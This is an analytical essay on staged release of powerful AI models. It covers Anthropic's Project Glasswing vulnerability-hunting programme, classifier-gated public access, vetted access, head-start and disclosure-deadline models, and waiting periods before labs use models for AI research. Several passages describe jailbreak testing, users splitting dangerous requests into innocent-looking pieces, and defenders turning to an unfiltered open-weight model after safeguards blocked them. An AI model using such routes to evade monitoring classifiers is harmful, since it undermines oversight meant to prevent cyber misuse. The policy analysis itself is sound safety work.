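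The programme, Project Glasswing, started with eleven outside launch partners. Anthropic names three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four companies known for their hardware (Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a further $4 million in donations for open-source security.

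After about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Outsiders can't check most of these figures yet, because the industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw to give users time to update.

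Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as severe. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were as severe as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 severe flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 severe flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A head start helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws they find before attackers get a similar model, so its best length depends heavily on how fast they can patch.

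### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Anthropic counts Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, among the model's outside testers, and Mozilla has published the most detailed account of the model at work. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that Firefox 150, released the same week in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

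Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Attackers would usually have to combine such a flaw with others to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence. Some of the bugs Mozilla fixed were 15 or 20 years old.

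The increase from 22 to 271 flaws overstates how much better the new model was, because Mozilla also built new software between the two scans. This software let models write and run tests, discard false alarms and search many files in parallel. Mozilla credits both the software and the stronger models for the increase. Mozilla had already found many previously unknown flaws by running the public Opus 4.6 with the same software, so organisations without access to Mythos Preview could have made considerable progress too.

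They would also have needed people to fix the bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Few small software projects could respond on that scale, even with free access to the model.

### How the public got a comparable model

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in areas that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic repeated that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

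A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, describing its safeguards as "now robust enough". The final tests may have finished that week, or the earlier statement may have been out of date when it appeared. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic had not published the standard its safeguards had to meet.

The evidence at launch was fairly good. Bug bounty participants, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

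Fable 5 gave the public Mythos-level ability in most areas, but not in hacking. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of cyber misuse, dangerous biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they detect any, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn acknowledged that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. She said the company expected this to decline with further testing.

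Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards, and planned a third arrangement for biologists.

| Users | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (Fable 5) | Filtered | Filtered |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Allowed | Filtered |
| Selected biology researchers (planned) | Filtered | Allowed |

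This is a better design than a single queue for the whole model. A novelist gets the improved writing without waiting for Anthropic to solve cyber misuse, and a biologist doesn't need access to hacking tools. But it depends on the classifiers recognising dangerous requests, including ones that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

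### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, with paying users due to follow within days. Access can stay limited to vetted users for as long as a model's cyber abilities are dangerous. A gap of a few days can be long enough to find technical faults and perhaps an obvious jailbreak, but it is too short for partners to repair much software.

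Vetting users lets a company release a dangerous function before it has filters that can separate good uses from bad ones. Vetting can fail if an approved employee turns criminal or someone steals a login. Each applicant also takes work to vet, which limits how fast access can grow. In June, Penn had no clear timeline for Anthropic's wider programme of this kind.

### Where staging goes wrong

Early users can be too few or too unlike the public. The Glasswing partners were mostly large organisations with professional security teams. Their experience was strong evidence of how well the model finds flaws, but it couldn't show how criminals would attack the filters or how teenagers would treat the model in conversation. Anthropic filled part of this gap with red-teaming and the bug bounty. A later stage with a small random sample of ordinary users would have filled more of it.

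Leaks can end a staged release early. According to Solaiman, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The risk grows with each recipient. If every partner had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A hosted release is safer because partners don't hold the weights. They can still share logins, though, and their lists of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers.

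The developer may also favour its customers or business allies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and for two months they could use a tool that most of their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Anthropic had good reasons to include them, since their products protect many other organisations, but early access also gave them a commercial advantage. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. The Firefox results are good evidence that the danger was real, though Anthropic could still benefit from the attention.

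One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose who gets access. Shevlane suggests that developers could hand these decisions to other bodies, or that governments could regulate them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers and sort users by purpose, from learning to frontier work. This would reduce favouritism, but regulators would need enough technical staff to judge applications quickly. As a smaller first step, developers could publish their selection criteria and let an outside body hear appeals. Anthropic did explain part of its reasoning for the second group. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

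That criterion makes sense for a scarce resource, but it excludes small defenders almost by definition. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After its expansion, the programme included about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of them. A hospital that runs other companies' software still benefits when those companies fix it, provided the hospital installs the updates, but a small firm that writes its own software benefits much less. Anthropic offered such firms a scanning tool based on its public models and gave some security teams the partners' methods on request. These measures help, but they don't provide access to the strongest model.

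A company can also move from one stage to the next on schedule, regardless of the evidence. OpenAI came close to doing this with its final GPT-2 release, when it kept to its plan even though larger models had appeared elsewhere. Fixed dates do help customers plan, and they prevent a company from keeping a restriction longer than it can justify. A sensible compromise would set a minimum length for each stage, a result the model must achieve before the next stage begins, and a date by which the company must explain any further delay.

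### Why open weights can't be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model can stage its release only until it publishes the weights. It can first host the model itself, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for eleven days, give it to selected testers, or publish smaller versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. After it publishes the weights, it can't control the copies. Shevlane points out that someone who shares information can't take it back, and that recipients can easily pass it on. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

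A developer can take a hosted model offline after release, which isn't possible with a model people have already downloaded. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline when the US government imposed export controls on it, then restored it worldwide about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

A developer that hosts its model can rely partly on evidence that arrives after launch, because it can still act on it, whereas a developer releasing open weights needs nearly all its evidence before release. The open-weights developer also has to test what people could do after removing the safeguards, because the model's good record while hosted may depend on filters that aren't included in the download.

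### What developers disclose about their stages

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclosed about their main models. Seven disclosed the stages of their release. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave some users specialised access, and roughly how many of those users were in universities, industry, non-profits and governments. The scores cover models that were current in May 2025, so they don't include Project Glasswing.

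Even a developer that discloses its stages may reveal little about how it uses them. Google told the index that a release "may start with testing internally", then go to trusted outside testers and a small portion of its users. It may also add countries and languages gradually, and it requires further tests before it offers a product to people under 18. The order is sensible, but Google gave no durations, group sizes or results that would stop a release. Anthropic was more specific about Glasswing, publishing the names of its launch partners, the approximate number of later ones, and how many flaws they had found. It still didn't publish the test its safeguards had to pass before the public got the model, so nobody outside the company could check whether Anthropic had enough evidence that they worked when it released Fable 5.

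## How long a head start for defenders should last: two formal models

A head start like the one Project Glasswing gave its members must last long enough for defenders to fix flaws before attackers get a similar AI model. A longer head start costs the developer more, and attackers may find an equally good model elsewhere in the meantime. Two papers from July 2026 try to calculate the best length, and both start from an older problem in software security.

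### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, has followed a *90+30 policy*, which gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to install it.

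*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) is the standard analysis of such deadlines. In its model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The best deadline falls between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy. Suppose a vendor could patch a flaw in 40 days if it hurried, but would take 150 if nobody pressed it. Publishing at once exposes users for at least 40 days to every attacker who reads the report. Keeping the flaw secret indefinitely exposes them for 150 days to any attacker who finds it independently. A deadline of about 45 days gives the vendor enough time to patch the flaw and a good reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019) credited its deadlines with faster repairs, including a 40% faster response from one vendor.

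AI is now shortening these deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers are more likely than before to find the same flaw while the vendor is working on it. They can also use a patch to work out, almost immediately, how to attack unpatched computers, so the extra 30 days of secrecy no longer protect anyone. Project Zero will cut its 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic is going straight from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change applies from 2027.

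Keeping software flaws secret protects users only while attackers can't easily find them on their own. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) models a vendor, its users and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. AI is making that search easy. If attackers will find a flaw anyway, keeping it secret gives defenders little extra time, but defenders can still gain time by having a better AI model than the attackers.

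### A race between patches and attacks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous generation until the window ends. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the new model from both sides for the whole 48-week game.

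The defender and attacker then race over one, two or three software flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the patched and unpatched software to learn how to exploit the flaw. A successful attack does 1 unit of damage a week if no user has the patch, and proportionally less as more users install it.

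Most steps succeed with a probability that depends on which AI model the player has. Both sides can see each other's progress and play as well as possible, so Landolt and colleagues can work backward from the last week to find the expected damage for any window. The developer chooses the window with the highest payoff:

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, a negative number made up of the expected damage and a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The developer's loss for each week of delay is c, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05. A 24-week window therefore means a loss of 1.2 units, equal to the damage from 1.2 weeks of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw.

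The defender's main problem is having more steps to complete. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. When both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues use weekly probabilities of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. The attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, for a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks, to ship a patch. The table gives the same calculation for the other AI models in the paper, for a single flaw and without the attacker's shortcut through the patch.

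| AI model on both sides | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Better AI makes both sides much faster, but the attacker gains more. On average, the defender finishes before the attacker with GPT-4o but three weeks after the attacker with Mythos Preview. Users still take nine weeks to install a patch, however good the AI is. When both sides always have the same model, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues fairly call this a Red Queen's race, in which the defender has to run faster just to stay in place.

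A head start lets the patch arrive before the exploit instead of after it. A defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch in about 10 weeks, while an attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs about 12 for an exploit. With two flaws, the developer's best head start is 24 weeks. It lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, the same as when both sides had GPT-4o. Compared with a public release, the defender's welfare is 3.48 units higher. The developer's payoff rises by 2.28 units, which is the defender's gain minus a 1.2-unit loss from the delay.

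With only one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, probably because the defender takes one step a week and needs about 10 weeks to ship one patch, so two patches take about twice as long. If so, the best head start lasts about as long as the defender's repairs, plus a few weeks for users to start installing them. A much longer window adds little. When Landolt and colleagues kept the attacker one generation behind, the defender gained 3.75 units, only 0.27 more than with the 24-week window.

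### Where the 24 weeks come from

The nine-week installation time is the best-supported input to this result. It comes from a 2025 industry report, which put the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector at 63 days. Most of the other inputs are much less certain.

The weekly success rates come from a panel of AI-simulated experts. The panel is based on the Delphi method, which combines estimates from human specialists. Landolt and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five roles, including a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same benchmark results and system cards, then estimated how often each AI model would complete each step in a week.

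To allow for disagreement on the panel, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each new model and solved the one-flaw game again. Having some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it was best in 95%, and most of the best head starts lasted between 9 and 15 weeks. But one AI model played all five roles on the panel, so the roles probably share that model's mistakes, and the true uncertainty is likely to be wider.

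Benchmarks measure whether an AI model can do a task, but a high score doesn't show how much a security team will get done in a week. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about seven weeks to get from a known flaw to a shipped patch, but Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for severe flaws that the model had found. If the game's defender is too slow, the 24 weeks may be too long. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion into calendar time is approximate.

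Landolt and colleagues did not base the cost of delay on any measurement. They tried values from 0 to 0.5 and picked 0.05 from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. This choice makes the example interesting, but it also largely determines the answer, because the best window gets shorter as the cost rises.

In the earlier example of a company with $50 billion in revenue, a delayed model deferred about $96 million a week. For that to equal 0.05 units, the company would have to value one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw at about $1.9 billion. That is plausible for a flaw in a major operating system, but not for one in most other software. The company would also have to care about other people's losses as much as its own. If it counted only a tenth of them, its cost of delay would be 0.5, the top of the range, and its best head start would probably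 be much shorter. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a developer may therefore choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

Their finding about which steps matter most is more useful than the 24-week figure. The defender's speed at testing and writing patches had the largest effect on both welfare and the success of attacks, and the attacker's speed at learning from a patch had the smallest. A developer that gives defenders a head start should therefore help them write and test patches, as well as give them a tool that finds more flaws.

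### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

In the game, an attacker can't get a better AI model until the window ends. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops that assumption and starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute for it. A spy agency might steal the weights, train its own model on the withheld model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer who maintains open-source software often has none of these options.

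Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, which is its chance per year of getting an adequate substitute while it still lacks one. Rates for independent routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.5 for theft and 0.45 for foreign models has a total of 0.95. With a constant rate s, the average wait is 1/s years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−st)

In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Commey chose the two rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

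The paper's central result, "access inversion", is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders get whenever the attackers' rate is higher. Commey proves this with a discount rate ρ, which makes access in later years count for less. The value of a group's access is then

s / (ρ × (s + ρ))

At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, this gives 2.09 discounted years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, a difference of about two months. The inversion is therefore modest under Commey's assumptions, though it grows if attackers find substitutes much faster.

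Releasing the model after a year would help a larger share of whichever group is less likely to have a substitute already. At the baseline rates, release would give the capability to 50% of defenders and 39% of sophisticated attackers. If defenders were faster than attackers at getting substitutes, release would mostly help attackers. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, it would give the capability to 22% of defenders and 82% of attackers.

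The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions can slow down a defender. Its staff wanted to use AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran themselves. Hugging Face found a substitute quickly, but a smaller organisation might not have had the computers or expertise to run one.

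Despite access inversion, withholding a model can be worthwhile even if every spy agency already has something as good. This is because Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute and would gain almost the full capability from a public release.

The paper compares four policies by adding up their benefits to users, expected harm and irreversible losses. Each turned out best under some conditions.

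| Policy | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | Severe opportunistic misuse, slow substitutes |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | High misuse, but large benefits from wide defensive use |
| Open weights with safeguards immediately | Moderate misuse, fast substitutes |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse |

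Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defenders-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on which inputs Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when the range of inputs was wider, and in only 8% when it was narrower. Commey also assumes that users benefit more from open weights than from controlled access, which favours release. When Commey made this extra benefit small, controlled access did much better.

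### The chance that defenders finish in time

A head start protects people only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and w the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes in a short interval dt around time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt. The chance that attackers still lack a substitute at that time is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to w gives the chance of success:

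m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

If defenders need three months on average, their rate m is 4 a year. With Commey's attacker rate of 0.95, m/(m + s) is 4/4.95, or 81%. A three-month window multiplies this by 0.71, for a 57% chance of success, and a six-month window gives 74%. But 4 is the highest defender rate in Commey's main set of combinations. The paper's baseline is 2.5, an average of almost five months, which gives a 42% chance with a three-month window and 60% with a six-month window.

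| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 51% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| 5 months | 5.5 months | 37% | 48% | 53% | 53% |

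Defenders who deploy faster can manage with a much shorter window. Those who need three months do almost as well with a three-month window as those who need five months do with a six-month window. Extending a window beyond six months adds very little when substitutes arrive quickly, because attackers will often have a substitute by then. In Commey's extreme example, defenders need an average of two years and attackers an average of three months. A one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an indefinite one does no better.

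The formula describes a single typical defender. Applied to many defenders, it gives the share expected to finish in time, but only among those admitted to the programme. If a programme covers half of the important software and 57% of its members finish in time, most of the important software is still exposed when attackers catch up.

The formula is also slightly too pessimistic about short windows, because it assumes attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the thirtieth. Nobody is likely to match a new frontier model within days unless they steal it.

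Commey treats the defenders' speed as fixed, and in the game they always work as fast as they can. But Arora and colleagues' work on deadlines suggests that people may hurry less when they have more time. In an invented example, if doubling the window from three months to six also doubled the defenders' average time from three months to six, the chance of success would fall from 57% to 52%. A developer offering a long head start should probably ask for progress along the way.

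### Why the two papers can give different advice

The game supports a head start of three to six months after a large jump in hacking ability. Commey's baseline gives a best window of 1.72 years, close to the paper's two-year maximum, but Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. Extending the window from one year to 1.72 raises the chance that defenders finish in time by only about two percentage points. The longer wait is better in Commey's calculation mainly because it delays opportunistic misuse and the irreversible publication of the weights. That reason is weaker for a developer that will only host its model.

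The papers also disagree about when a head start stops being useful. In Landolt and colleagues' model, a larger jump in capability justifies a longer head start because it puts defenders further ahead, but in Commey's, the jump's size matters less if attackers can soon get something similar. At the rate Commey uses for attackers finding a substitute, there is a 35% chance that they find one before a 24-week head start ends. If they need 5.5 months on average, the chance is 64%. Once attackers have a substitute, the delay keeps hurting the developer even though defenders have lost most of their advantage.

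Commey, however, leaves out the details of the race that Landolt and colleagues describe. In Commey's model, a defender either has protection or doesn't, and attackers never learn anything from a patch. A window can therefore look successful when defenders have shipped their patches but many users haven't installed them. Adding the nine weeks that installation takes would lower the chances in the table considerably, especially for a three-month window.

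Neither paper fits Project Glasswing exactly. The public got a comparable model after nine weeks, a shorter head start than is optimal in the game, even for a single flaw. But in both papers public release ends the head start, whereas Anthropic's filters let the defenders keep an advantage in cybersecurity after the release.

### What measurements would help

The most important number to measure is how long defenders take to protect their users. The evidence so far suggests that large companies are fast and volunteer projects are slow. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 American organisations in Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing group more than doubled its disclosures of flaws, adding about 36 a month per member. Its members took about as long as before to fix flaws reported by outsiders,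 and Mosk's data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors usually passed on a fix within a day of a flaw's publication.

These figures cover only flaws that companies had already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners had found far more flaws than these, so they may still have a backlog of repairs. Mosk also couldn't observe when users installed the patches, and installation is the slowest step in the game.

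The record for open-source projects looks much worse. By late May 2026, maintainers had patched 14% of the severe flaws Anthropic had reported. If those reports were four weeks old on average, which is a guess, m would be about 2 a year, a little below Commey's baseline. According to a post on the security site Openwall (2026), Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities as patched. Assuming the same average age, m would be below 1.

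Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a severe flaw seems to conflict with this. If it applied to every report, about 86% of flaws reported four weeks earlier would have had a patch. The average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which are the quick ones. Later data are also unclear. The security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic listed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger.

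The time attackers need to find a substitute is even harder to measure, because spy agencies and criminals don't announce what they have. The public release of a comparable model sets an upper limit on that time for anyone able to run it. According to AISI figures that Commey cites, the best open-weight models in July 2026 did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By October, six months after Glasswing began, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on such tasks. Both findings suggest that Commey's average of 13 months is too long, and that a head start of much more than six months would now protect few people against skilled attackers.

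Counting actual attacks seems the most direct test, but it will take a long time. Mosk found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing group's newly disclosed flaws than before. The number they exploited didn't change, so the share probably fell only because the group was disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers were too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The game predicts that a head start cuts attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release, which is too small an effect for Mosk's data to detect.

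Until better measurements exist, a developer can base the length of a head start on defenders' progress as well as on a date. Commey recommends tying it to results such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise ship a fix. The developer should also review its decision if a comparable foreign model appears or if defenders don't deliver the protection they promised. For Glasswing, that would have meant checking how many users had installed the patches and how close the best open-weight models had come, and ending the head start early if attackers had caught up.

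## Waiting periods set by companies and governments

A waiting period lasts for a minimum time set in advance, whereas a developer can end a head start as soon as defenders have finished their repairs. A waiting period can apply to the developer's own staff as well as to the public, so it can slow the use of each new model to build the next. In the last weeks of 2026, waiting periods went from a proposal on a forum to an experiment at Anthropic and a bill in California.

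*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, posting as annawang, 2026) separates three choices that shape any waiting period. The wait can last a set number of days or until the developer meets some condition. It can block public release, internal use or the training of later checkpoints. It can start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one the developer ends up using.

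The effect of a waiting period depends on when it starts and which uses of the model it blocks, as well as on its length. A 60-day wait that starts at the first checkpoint may end before training does, in which case it delays nothing. If the wait starts when the weights are final, it holds back a finished model for two months. If the rule blocks only public release, the company's researchers can use the model throughout the wait.

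### Filing a model's fingerprint with an auditor

In the version that annawang favours, a developer may use a checkpoint only for safety testing until X days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The auditor can later check that the model in use matches the filed hash without holding a copy of the model.

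Training continues during the wait. Suppose X is 10 and the developer files checkpoints on 1, 8 and 15 March. Staff can use the first from 11 March, the second from 18 March and the third from 25 March. They get a better model every week, though it is always at least ten days old.

The proposal does not extend the block to training, and annawang gives two reasons for this. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission halted training. Researchers would also keep improving their methods during the pause, so the next model would be a bigger jump once training resumed.

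The waiting period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include faults that appear only when many copies of a model work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when the model keeps a memory between tasks.

A rule requiring a ten-day wait before ordinary internal use would have improved on the 24 hours that Anthropic gave its reviewers before staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely. Reviewers could have run the long tasks they had no time for. But much of the worst behaviour was discovered through ordinary internal use, so staff might have encountered some of the same incidents once the wait ended.

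### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

Amodei's proposal, from 30 November 2026, is instead meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, generation after generation, without people intervening or understanding the process. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies already use AI to write code and filter data, so he looked for a rule that would draw a line somewhere between that work and full automation.

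He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could sell a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" or use it for other work, but could not use it to improve future frontier models. This could reverse the usual order, with the public getting a model on the day it was finished and the company's own AI researchers getting it two months later.

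The wait would be long compared with the time between releases. If a company finishes a model every seven weeks, it would finish the next one 11 days before a 60-day wait ended, so no model could help with any part of its immediate successor's training.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It is unclear whether "the frontier" means Anthropic's own best model or the best from any company. If it means the best from any company, a Claude model less capable than a rival's would be exempt.

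Patel supports the longer wait but wants to add a condition. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. A filtered version would count, so Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been on sale for 90 days. This would prevent the gap between private and public models from growing unnoticed. But in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) fears that the incentives would be "too perverse". One danger is that a company would release a model before its safeguards were ready so that the 90 days would start sooner.

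These rules differ widely when applied to Mythos Preview. The table is based on the assumption that training ended and Anthropic filed the model's hash on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using it widely.

| Rule | Use it blocks | What starts the clock | First day the model could help with AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang, 10 days at first | All internal use except safety testing | Filing the hash | 6 March |
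| Anthropic's experiment, 14 days | Research to make future models more capable | End of training | 10 March |
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | Improving future frontier models | End of training | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel, 90 days | Building a successor | Public release (Fable 5, 9 June) | 7 September |

Anthropic kept training the model after 24 February. Under annawang's rule, each new version would need its own waiting period, so staff would have received the final version later than the table shows.

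### Which delay lasted six weeks

Amodei announced other delays in the same essay, and the news reports are easy to confuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a training delay of at least six weeks.

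The six-week delay applies to "the pretraining of our next model", according to the essay passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. This pause delays a model that does not exist yet, while the pause in general release keeps new models from customers and the 14-day wait keeps a finished model out of capability research.

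Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back at all, since the company might have just finished pre-training some models and might need its computers for post-training anyway. No public information confirms this or rules it out. Evaluators embedded in the company could probably find out by checking the original schedule.

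### How much time a waiting period buys

Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated both of Amodei's waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but both simulated delays are much shorter than that.

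The delay is fairly short because staff continue their research with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one. But the delay is longer than 60 days because the effects add up. Working with a weaker model makes the next model late, so the company also starts using that one late, and the model after it arrives even later.

The wait has a stronger effect when research is moving fast. At twice the historical pace, a 60-day wait leaves researchers using a tool that is four months of ordinary progress behind. At ten times the historical pace, the tool is about twenty months behind. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

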